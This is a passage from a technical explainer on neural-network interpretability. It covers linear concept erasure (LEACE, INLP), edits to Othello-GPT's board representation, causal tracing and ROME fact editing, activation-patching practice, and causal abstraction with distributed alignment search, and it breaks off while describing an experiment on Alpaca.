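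More precise methods start from the average activation for each label. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes mean projection, which removes the direction between two labels' averages. On word vectors, a single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed other relations between words less.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why averages are enough. No linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the activation if, and only if, the average activation is the same for every label. This holds for every convex loss, a class that includes the usual training objectives for linear probes. The method they derive, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

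r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average activation over all inputs. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part of the result that varies with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting this part removes the information linear probes could use to predict the property, in one step and without training a classifier.

If the activations have a mean of zero and vary equally in every direction, W changes nothing. For a property with two values, the formula then reduces to the single projection above, with φ pointing from one class's average to the other's. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that, under the same conditions, steering a generative model to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE, so steering away from a property can be the same operation as removing it.

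With LEACE, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed 41 directions for dependency labels instead of 779. Word accuracy fell from 94.1 to 86.8 per cent, a loss of about 7 points rather than the original 87. Removing 41 random directions left it at 93.7 per cent. Removing the directions for fine and coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy to 71.0 and 90.2 per cent, and random removal again caused almost no loss. So BERT seems to use these properties at its last layer, but much less than the original figures suggest.

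The choice of erasure method also affects where a property seems to matter. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE only 17, so INLP's peak at layer 6 may reflect damage to other information. Even a precise method may remove features that correlate with the target.

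### What linear erasure leaves behind

A neuron can carry information about whether a subject is singular or plural even when its average activation is the same for both. Suppose that its activation is −3 or 3 for plural subjects and −1 or 1 for singular ones, with all four values equally common. Both averages are zero, so a linear probe trained in the usual way gives the neuron no weight. But squaring the activation gives 9 for every plural subject and 1 for every singular one. A network can do something similar in one layer. One neuron passes on positive values, another passes on negative values with the sign reversed, and their sum is 3 for plural and 1 for singular.

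Even a linear rule, "plural if the activation is above 2", gives the right answer three times out of four here. The theorem allows this because it concerns average loss, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks examples. A linear score can still be informative by that measure when the averages are equal.

If a network's output doesn't change after linear erasure of a property, the network may still be using that property in a nonlinear form. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can hide a property from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

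### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In the best-known case where probing and intervention agree, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) edited a property instead of erasing it. For *Emergent World Representations*, they trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board. A move is legal only if it encloses some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs then change colour. Othello-GPT received only lists of squares such as "C5" and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time.

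Othello-GPT could not have learned to make legal moves by memorising games. When retrained without any games that opened on C5, which make up a quarter of the game tree, it still made illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time on test games. Nonlinear probes could read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network.

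Li and colleagues then edited the board state that the probe decoded. To turn a white disc black, they adjusted the activation in small steps until the nonlinear probe classified the disc as black, and repeated this at each later layer. If N moves were legal on the edited board, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Without the edit, the network averaged 2.68 of these errors, because its predictions still fitted the original board. The edit reduced the average to 0.12.

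The same edits worked on boards that no legal game can produce, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards never appeared in training, so the network can't have been reproducing moves that followed them there. The researchers used the rules of Othello to predict the new legal moves on each edited board, and the network's output matched them almost exactly. This match is stronger evidence of use than a loss of accuracy, which many kinds of damage can cause.

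Linear probes for black and white did badly, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes succeed if they distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same result, with accuracy rising from 90.8 per cent in the first layer to 99.5 per cent in the last.

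The two descriptions of the board, by colour and by ownership, differ only by whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. No weighted sum of "mine or yours" and "whose turn" can express this rule, so a linear probe can fail to find colour even when the network encodes ownership linearly.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the board in a simpler way. To change an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activation at every layer. This worked about as well as the nonlinear method, reducing the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. When they removed a disc by pushing the activation towards "empty", the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02. The later layers evidently respond to these directions.

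They don't think their result contradicts the earlier one, and they suspect that whether a feature counts as "linear" depends on how we describe it. They imagine a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron holding the squared distance between two objects. The neuron encodes distance nonlinearly but encodes squared distance, which Newton's law uses, linearly.

Othello-GPT doesn't seem to rely only on its representation of the board. From about the thirtieth move, it often has the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the probes need to read the whole board. When the board is nearly full, a simpler rule may be enough, since most empty squares are likely to be legal. Yet editing the board representation in this part of the game still reduces the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways to find legal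 moves.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and very similar features across models. They consider this much stronger evidence than earlier studies provided. Their findings suggest that the original result wasn't peculiar to one network, but accuracy and similarity alone can't show that the models use this information about the board.

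### When the two tests disagree

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a network in which probing and intervention give conflicting results in both directions. It is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and keeps an activation, called a token, for each. An additional token, CLS, collects information from the others and provides the final answer. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer version to count one to ten black shapes on a blank background until it made no errors on the training or test images.

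One study trained linear probes to read the total count of objects in an image from one token at a time. To test whether the network used a token, the study used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. In the simplest case, the image in one run contained objects A and B, and the image in the other run contained only A.

When Huang and Chang copied B's token into the image without B at early layers, the answer changed from 1 to 2, as expected if the token simply recorded that an object was there. Surprisingly, copying A's token at a middle layer also changed the answer, even though A was in both images. The answer went from 1 to 2 when they copied the token from the two-object image into the one-object image, and from 2 to 1 when they copied it the other way. A's token must have carried some information about the rest of the image, but the probes could recover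 the count only weakly from object tokens at these layers.

In the final layers, the probes read the count from object tokens with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. By the middle layers, the probes could also read the count from the CLS token with about 90 per cent accuracy, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

The final-layer object tokens show that a network can hold accurate, easily read information that has no further effect. This is partly due to the network's design, because nothing in the other tokens can reach the answer after CLS has collected information from them for the last time. A researcher who ran only the probes might have concluded that the network stores the count in the object tokens.

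The middle-layer object tokens show that a weak probe score doesn't rule out an effect on the output. They may carry only a rough count, which would explain both the weak score and the effect. In one test, Huang and Chang started with an image of a single rectangle and patched in tokens from an image of that rectangle and three squares. Copying the rectangle's token raised the answer to 2, and copying a square's token as well raised it to 3 at some layers. Copying the tokens for the rectangle and two squares never produced 4, the other image's count, so the tokens could move the answer towards that count without fully determining it.

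The probes may also have missed information, because they were linear, used one object token per image and had only 750 training images for ten possible counts. Patching replaces everything in a token at once, so it shows that something in A's token affects the answer, but not whether it is a count or an intermediate signal. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all with one trained network, and they call their account of how information moves through it preliminary.

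### When later layers undo the change

The middle-layer CLS token is the hardest case to interpret. The network may not yet use the count there, but Huang and Chang suggest that later layers are still writing information from the object tokens into CLS. If so, a copied count of 2 may have no lasting effect because the object tokens still indicate 1 and the later layers write that count back into CLS.

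Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's activation at the fifth layer to change the colour of the disc on C4, but at the sixth layer the probe gave the original colour again. They had edited only the activation at the latest move, so later layers could still use information about the old board from activations at earlier moves. The change lasted only after they repeated the edit at further layers, which is why their method edits one layer after another.

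Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers of Othello-GPT to change its predictions. They suggest that information written by earlier layers may remain available in the residual stream, or that the network may repair its computation after an intervention. McGrath and colleagues reported this kind of repair in language models and called it the Hydra effect, but Nanda and colleagues did not establish that it occurs in Othello-GPT.

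Erased information can return in later layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers could still recover them, with accuracy only about 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The later layers may have extracted information that remained in nonlinear form, or recomputed the parts of speech from other information.

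If an intervention doesn't change the output, the network may not use the property, or it may use the property and compensate for the intervention. For example, if an auditor erases race from one layer of a hiring model and the scores don't change, the auditor has not shown that the model doesn't use race.

One remedy is to erase the property at every layer. Belrose and colleagues do this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to the first layer, passes the altered activations to the second, and repeats this through the last layer. INLP would do too much damage to be used this way. They scrubbed parts of speech from LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, and measured its prediction loss in bits per byte of text. The loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. With an older and less precise erasure method it rose to 3.24, which would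 have made the model seem far more dependent on parts of speech.

Scrubbing makes it harder for later layers to restore a property, but it still removes only information that linear probes can detect. Even if the loss had stayed at 0.69, the model might have been using information about parts of speech that was encoded nonlinearly.

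## What does causal tracing locate?

Researchers need a probe or a set of labels to identify a property before they can erase or edit it. They need neither for activation patching, which copies activations from one run to another, as Huang and Chang did in their counting experiments. Causal tracing is a form of patching in which researchers damage the input, then copy in activations from the undamaged run to find which ones restore the original answer.

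### Three runs on one prompt

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to look for where a language model stores facts. The method compares three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. Clean run: the model reads the prompt, and the researchers store its activation at every layer and every token.
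2. Corrupted run: they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model loses much of its information about the subject.
3. Restored run: they keep the noise, but at one layer and one token they replace the activation with the stored one. The later layers then compute as usual.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example in which the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. They express what a restoration achieves as a fraction of this drop:

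recovered effect = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted).

Suppose restoring the last token of "Needle" at a middle layer raises the probability to 0.6. The recovered effect is then (0.6 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.65. A value of 0 means the restoration did nothing, and 1 means it brought the probability all the way back to its original value. Repeating the third run for every layer and token gives a map of where restoration works.

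### Total, direct and indirect effects

The third run comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable (the mediator). *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may have its own effect on the disease being treated.

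- The total effect is the difference in recovery between taking the drug and not taking it, with patients free to take aspirin as they normally would.
- The direct effect is the change when patients take the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.
- The indirect effect is the change when patients don't take the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

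A drug trial can't normally measure the last two, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. But researchers can run the same network under both conditions. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) did this to study gender bias. Their mediators were single neurons and attention heads (the components that move information from one word's position to another's).

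In causal tracing, the intact subject corresponds to the drug and the restored activation to the aspirin. The total effect is p_clean − p_corrupted, or 0.922 in the example, and the indirect effect is p_restored − p_corrupted, or 0.599. The recovered effect is the indirect effect divided by the total effect.

This fraction may not be a share of the total effect, because direct and indirect effects are only guaranteed to add up to the total in linear systems. Pearl imagines a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the patient recovers when given the drug.

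Causal tracing can miss components that work only in combination, because it only restores clean activations in a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider an output that needs two components at once. Restoring either one alone has no effect, because the other is still corrupted. Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, reveals both, because corrupting either one breaks the answer. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one changes nothing.

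### Facts at the last word of the subject

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The model has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. They repeated each corrupted run with ten samples of noise, whose standard deviation was three times that of the model's word vectors. On average, the noise reduced the probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.47 per cent.

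Restoration worked at two sites. One was the last token of the prompt, in the final layers. This was expected, because the model computes its prediction from there, and restoring the very last activation brings back the answer whatever the fact. The other site, which was new, was the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. The effect there was strongest at layer 15, where restoring a single activation recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

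Each layer of the model adds the outputs of its attention heads and of an MLP, which processes each token separately. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at once to get these figures, because restoring one layer's output usually had almost no effect.

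Meng and colleagues also restored an activation at this token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Activations from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. They inferred that the middle-layer MLPs take the subject as input and retrieve facts about it, and that attention later copies these facts to the end of the prompt.

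They found similar maps in larger models, including GPT-NeoX with 20 billion weights, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the experiment on Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. But some examples differ from the average. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", and for "Windows Media Player" it was "Windows".

A large effect at one site also doesn't show that the computation happens there. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a restored activation comes from a run in which every earlier layer was clean. It may only pass on a result that those layers computed.

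### Noise or another prompt

Causal tracing with noise is now uncommon. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used it much recently, and they recommend comparing two ordinary prompts instead. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, teaches patching this way. It copies activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". *Circuit-Diff* still uses noise to choose which layers to edit.

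The choice matters because adding noise to the subject and replacing it with a similar one can give different maps. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. When they restored MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which almost vanished with replacement. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they restored at once.

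Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise disrupts the network's normal operation. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". Certain heads, called name movers, copy the name they attend to. On intact sentences, these heads gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which made "John" the right answer, the heads attended to "John" in the same way. When they instead added noise to the second "John", the heads gave 0.26 of their attention to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the results with noise are illusory, and for some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping words gave a sharper peak than adding noise.

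Restoring an earlier group of heads, which normally steers the name movers, brought the answer back completely after the swap but only about halfway after noise. So a component may look unimportant in a noisy run because the components that depend on it no longer work properly. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score answers, warns that patching itself can also create unnatural activations, especially when researchers replace activations with zeros.

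The results also depend on how researchers measure the output. A model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers can track the probability of "Paris", or the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects, the effects at the last token of the subject added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect when measured by logit difference.

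Restoring several layers together also exaggerates a peak. With windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. For their MLP results, Meng and colleagues corrupted the prompt with noise, measured the effect as a change in probability, and restored ten layers at a time. On these factual prompts, all three choices make a strong site at the subject's last token more likely to appear. The result for single activations is firmer than the MLP results because it did not depend on a window.

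### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing facts in the model. Their method, ROME, alters the weights of one middle-layer MLP so that, for example, the model completes the Space Needle prompt with "Paris". The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

If causal tracing locates where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layers it identifies. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. For each fact and layer, they compared the effect recovered in tracing with the success of a ROME edit, measured by how much it raised the probability of the new answer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding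 the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Tracing had little variation left to explain, because ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. But the finding also held for other editing methods, other measures of success, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL. They then made the editing task more like tracing, for example by erasing the true fact or by training the model to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. Across these variants, tracing explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variance.

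Hase and colleagues think tracing and editing answer different questions, and they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. The question in tracing is which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas the question in editing is which weights to change to make the model answer differently. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model has accumulated at others. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly distinguishes the places where information takes effect during a run from the weights that supply it.

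This reply defends tracing, but if an edit would have worked at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 can't confirm that tracing picked the right one. Researchers who want to know where to edit can compare edits at different layers directly. *Circuit-Diff* uses traces to choose layers 3 to 10 and also tries the same 1,000 edits on eight different bands of layers.

### What the pair of prompts decides

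Patching finds the activations that matter for the difference between two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian version shows where it handles the language of the prompt. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" shows where it determines which fact to recall. Components that respond identically to both prompts don't show up, however necessary they are. For example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" won't reveal a component that restricts the answer to countries.

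When two prompts differ in more than one property, patching can't tell which property an activation carries. Take the sentence about John and Mary and two ways of changing it:

| Names in order | Who gives the milk | Answer | Position of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | John | Mary | second |
| John and Mary | Mary | John | first |
| Mary and John | Mary | John | second |

The first two sentences have different names as their answers, and those names are in different positions. If copying a head's output from the first sentence into the second changes the answer from "John" to "Mary", the head may carry the name "Mary" or the instruction "choose the second name", which also leads to "Mary". The third sentence has a different answer from the first, but in the same position. Copying the same output into the third sentence will push the answer towards "Mary" if the head carries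 the name, but will change nothing if the head carries only the position, because the answer is in second place in both sentences.

This choice can matter a lot, as Zhang and Nanda's results show. They missed most of the name movers when they corrupted only the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead. Some recent studies therefore use several contrasts. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) compares "The number of a's in apple is" with prompts that change the word, the letter or both. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, changes either the symbol of the correct option or its content, and remarks that the changed prompt "essentially defines the task".

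Statisticians have made a related objection to mediation analysis itself. *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects* (2023) criticises the usual indirect effect because its size depends on which level of the cause is the reference.

Noise is an especially imprecise contrast because it damages all the information about the subject at once. The site that Meng and colleagues found might carry the name "Space Needle", the fact that it is a tower, its location in Seattle, or all of these. The experiment with the frozen MLPs narrows this down a little. It suggests that the MLPs still have to process activations in the lowest layers before those activations can produce the answer, as one would expect if they carried the name but not yet the city.

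Good pairs of prompts are hard to construct. *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025) calls this a significant challenge. It replaces an entire relevant document with an irrelevant one, so its two prompts may differ in topic and wording as well as relevance. Patching by position also requires prompts with the same number of tokens, so the patching tests in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) had to exclude corruptions that add or remove words. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) instead patches in a head's average output over many clean runs, which should cancel out much of what is peculiar to any one prompt. But averaging can't separate two properties that vary together in every prompt. For example, an auditor who patches between job applications that always differ in both name and postcode can't tell which of the two caused an effect.

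Researchers can learn more by patching into a prompt where their hypotheses predict different answers. In "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a bottle of milk to", the answer is "Alice". If a head's output from the sentence about John and Mary means "choose the second name", copying it into this prompt should produce "Bob". If it carries the name itself, the answer should move towards "Mary", which isn't in the prompt.

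## What does causal abstraction test, and what follows if a network passes?

Causal abstraction uses patching to test a hypothesis about a network's whole computation. Researchers write down an algorithm that could solve the network's task, match its steps to parts of the network, and check whether replacing a step's value with its value from another input has the same effect on the algorithm as the matching swap has on the network.

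*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. One algorithm for this adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. If we give the algorithm 1, 2 and 3 but replace its intermediate sum with the one from 4, 5 and 6, it adds 9 to 3 and returns 12 instead of 6. To test whether the network works the same way, we run it on 1, 2 and 3 and patch in the activation from its run on 4, 5 and 6 at the place where we think it stores the intermediate sum. If we are right, the network should also return 12. If that place held the total of all three numbers, we would expect 15.

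### Causal models

Researchers compare a network with an algorithm by describing both as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable's value from other variables. In a network, the variables are neurons and the rules are weighted sums followed by nonlinear functions. In an algorithm, a variable might be "the sum of the first two numbers".

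An intervention overrides the rule for one or more variables, usually by fixing them at chosen values, and leaves the other rules unchanged. An interchange intervention fixes a variable at the value it would have on another input. The input the model is processing is the base, and the input that supplies the new value is the source. An interchange intervention on a network is called activation patching. Causal abstraction also makes the same intervention on the algorithm to predict what the patched network should do.

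*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses an example from psychology called hierarchical equality. A child or an animal sees two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether the shapes are related in the same way as the faces. The correct answer is "yes" for two diamonds with two smiling faces, because the items in each pair match. It is also "yes" for a diamond and a square with a smile and a frown, because neither pair matches. It is "no" for two diamonds with a smile and a frown, because only the shapes match.

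The obvious algorithm has four inputs, two intermediate variables and one output. Let A₁ and A₂ be the shapes (0 for a diamond, 1 for a square) and A₃ and A₄ the faces (0 for a frown, 1 for a smile).

- B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are the same, and 0 if they differ.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ and A₄ are the same, and 0 if they differ.
- C is 1 ("yes") if B₁ and B₂ are the same, and 0 ("no") if they differ.

### When an algorithm abstracts a network

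An algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a network if we can obtain it from the network by leaving out detail without misdescribing any cause or effect. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Abstraction* that this takes only three operations: ignoring some neurons, merging others into groups that each match one variable of the algorithm, and treating different activations of a group as the same value. For example, thousands of activations might all count as the value "same".

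The simplified description must also make the right predictions. For every intervention on the matched groups, two procedures have to give the same result. In one, we intervene on the network, run it and translate its state into the algorithm's terms. In the other, we translate the intervention first, then apply it to the algorithm and run that. In symbols,

τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i)),

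where L is the network (the low-level model), H is the algorithm (the high-level model) and i is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions.

Choosing an input counts as an intervention, so the algorithm must give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs. The definition requires much more, since many algorithms can give the same answers by different steps. But the translation only has to give the algorithm's counterpart for activations that some input produces in each group.

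### One swap by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network that this algorithm abstracts. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Its weights are:

```
W₁ =   1  −1   0   0     W₂ =   1  −1   1   0     W₃ =   1
      −1   1   0   0            1  −1   1   0            1
       0   0   1  −1           −1   1   0   1           −0.99
       0   0  −1   1           −1   1   0   1           −0.99
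```

Each column contains the weights for one neuron in the next layer. After each weighted sum, the network applies ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. The first hidden layer is therefore

h = (ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃)).

If the shapes match, the first two neurons are both 0. If the shapes differ, one of those neurons is 1. The other two neurons do the same for the faces.

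Let a be the sum of the first two neurons and b the sum of the last two, so that a is 1 when the shapes differ and b is 1 when the faces differ. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b, and the output is

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

The network's output is 0.01 if exactly one pair differs, and 0 otherwise. We read 0 as "yes" and any positive number as "no". The last two weights in W₃ must be negative, because with +0.99 the network would answer "no" when both pairs differ.

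We match B₁ to the first two neurons of the first hidden layer and translate their activations as "same" if they are equal and "different" if they are not. We match B₂ to the other two neurons in the same way, match C to the output, and ignore the second hidden layer.

Now take a base input of two squares, a smile and a frown, and a source input of a square, a diamond and two smiles. The correct answer to both is "no". The interchange intervention gives B₁ the value it has on the source:

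| Run | Input | B₁ | B₂ | Algorithm's answer | First hidden layer | y | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | no | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | no |
| Source | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | no | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.01 | no |
| Base, with B₁ from source | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | yes | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | yes |

In the algorithm, B₁ changes to "different" and now matches B₂, so the answer becomes "yes". In the network, we copy the first two neurons from the source and leave the other two unchanged. Then a and b are both 1, the sum before the last ReLU is −1.98, and the output is 0, which also means "yes".

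The swap produced a "yes" because the network combined the source's relation between shapes with the base's relation between faces, as the algorithm does. The swap can't have just carried the source's answer into the base run, since neither input produces a "yes" on its own.

### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) says that a score of 1 on every variable shows that all possible interventions have the same effect in both. With large networks, researchers estimate the score from a sample of base and source inputs.

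The small network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 pairs of base and source inputs. When we swap B₁, the two models agree on all of them, so its IIA is 1. Suppose instead that we matched B₁ to the first neuron alone. That neuron is 0 when the shapes are the same, but also when the first is a diamond and the second a square, because 0 − 1 is negative. Copying its value from such a source doesn't pass on the information that the shapes differ. The two models then agree on only 176 of the 256 pairs, an IIA of 0.69, even though the network still answers every ordinary input correctly. A low IIA may therefore mean that we have the wrong algorithm, or that we have matched the right one to the wrong neurons.

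Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests a hypothesis about which parts of a network do what, but it makes swaps that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. If the first two neurons record only whether the shapes match, we should be able to replace their activations on one matching input with those from any other matching input, and likewise for non-matching inputs. The method makes such replacements throughout the network at once, and uses activations from random inputs for the parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. The score is the share of the network's original performance that remains.

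Causal scrubbing is a demanding check on whether a hypothesis has left something out, whereas an interchange intervention keeps everything outside the swapped part at its base value. But Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the algorithm to choose replacement inputs and never intervenes on the algorithm itself. It therefore doesn't test whether changing a variable from "same" to "different" changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

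### Why trained networks need a rotation

In the hand-built network, separate neurons encode B₁ and B₂. Training seldom produces such a division, because each neuron tends to help encode several things at once. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how swapping whole neurons can therefore fail to reveal an algorithm that the network implements.

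Their smallest example is a network that computes "and". It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and rotates them by 20 degrees to get two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then checks that both are true.

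With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, we give the algorithm's variable for the first input its value from the source. The algorithm now has two true values and answers "true". In the network, the hidden activations are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. If we copy the first neuron's activation from the source to the base, we get (0.60, 0.94). These add up to only 1.54, so the network answers "false", and the algorithm seems to be wrong.

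The swap failed because each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs. If we rotate the activations back by 20 degrees before swapping, they become (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Copying the source's first number into the base now gives (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". Between the two swaps, we changed only the coordinates we use to describe the network's activations.

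Geiger, Wu and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention. In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand, so they find it by distributed alignment search (DAS):

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many dimensions to give each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Start with some rotation of the layer's activations.
3. For many pairs of base and source, rotate both activations, copy the dimensions assigned to a variable from source to base, rotate back and let the network finish.
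4. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the same swap, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make them agree more often.

DAS learns only the rotation, and the network's weights stay fixed. A rotation is one kind of alignment map. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) states the method for any learnable invertible function, and includes leftover dimensions for activity that doesn't affect the algorithm's variables.

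Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality, using random vectors for the objects. It answered correctly even for objects it hadn't seen in training. They then looked for the algorithm with variables B₁ and B₂. Searching for groups of whole neurons to match the variables gave a best IIA of 0.60 in the first layer, where chance is about 0.5. Using the whole neurons closest to the rotation that DAS had learned gave 0.73. The rotation itself gave 1.00 for a layer of 16 neurons with 8 dimensions for each variable.

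A rival algorithm, which stores the first object and leaves all comparison to the final step, had an IIA near 0.5 at that layer. For both algorithms, the researchers reported the best of three attempts at learning the rotation and measured IIA on the same data they used to learn it. Both choices can raise the score, but the rival still scored poorly.

The IIA for B₁ and B₂ was at most 0.67 in the second layer and near chance in the third, as we would expect if the network had combined the two relations into an answer by then.

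### Comparing prices in a language model

Searching for a rotation is harder in a language model, because each activation has thousands of dimensions and researchers don't know how many to assign to a variable. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended DAS to learn the number of dimensions along with the rotation. They applied it to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions.

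Wu and colleagues gave Alpaca a lower limit, an upper limit and an amount of money, and told it to say "yes" only if the amount lay between the limits. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. They compared four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly. They tested each at seven layers and many positions in the prompt, and reported the highest IIA. For comparison, they measured IIA with a random rotation.

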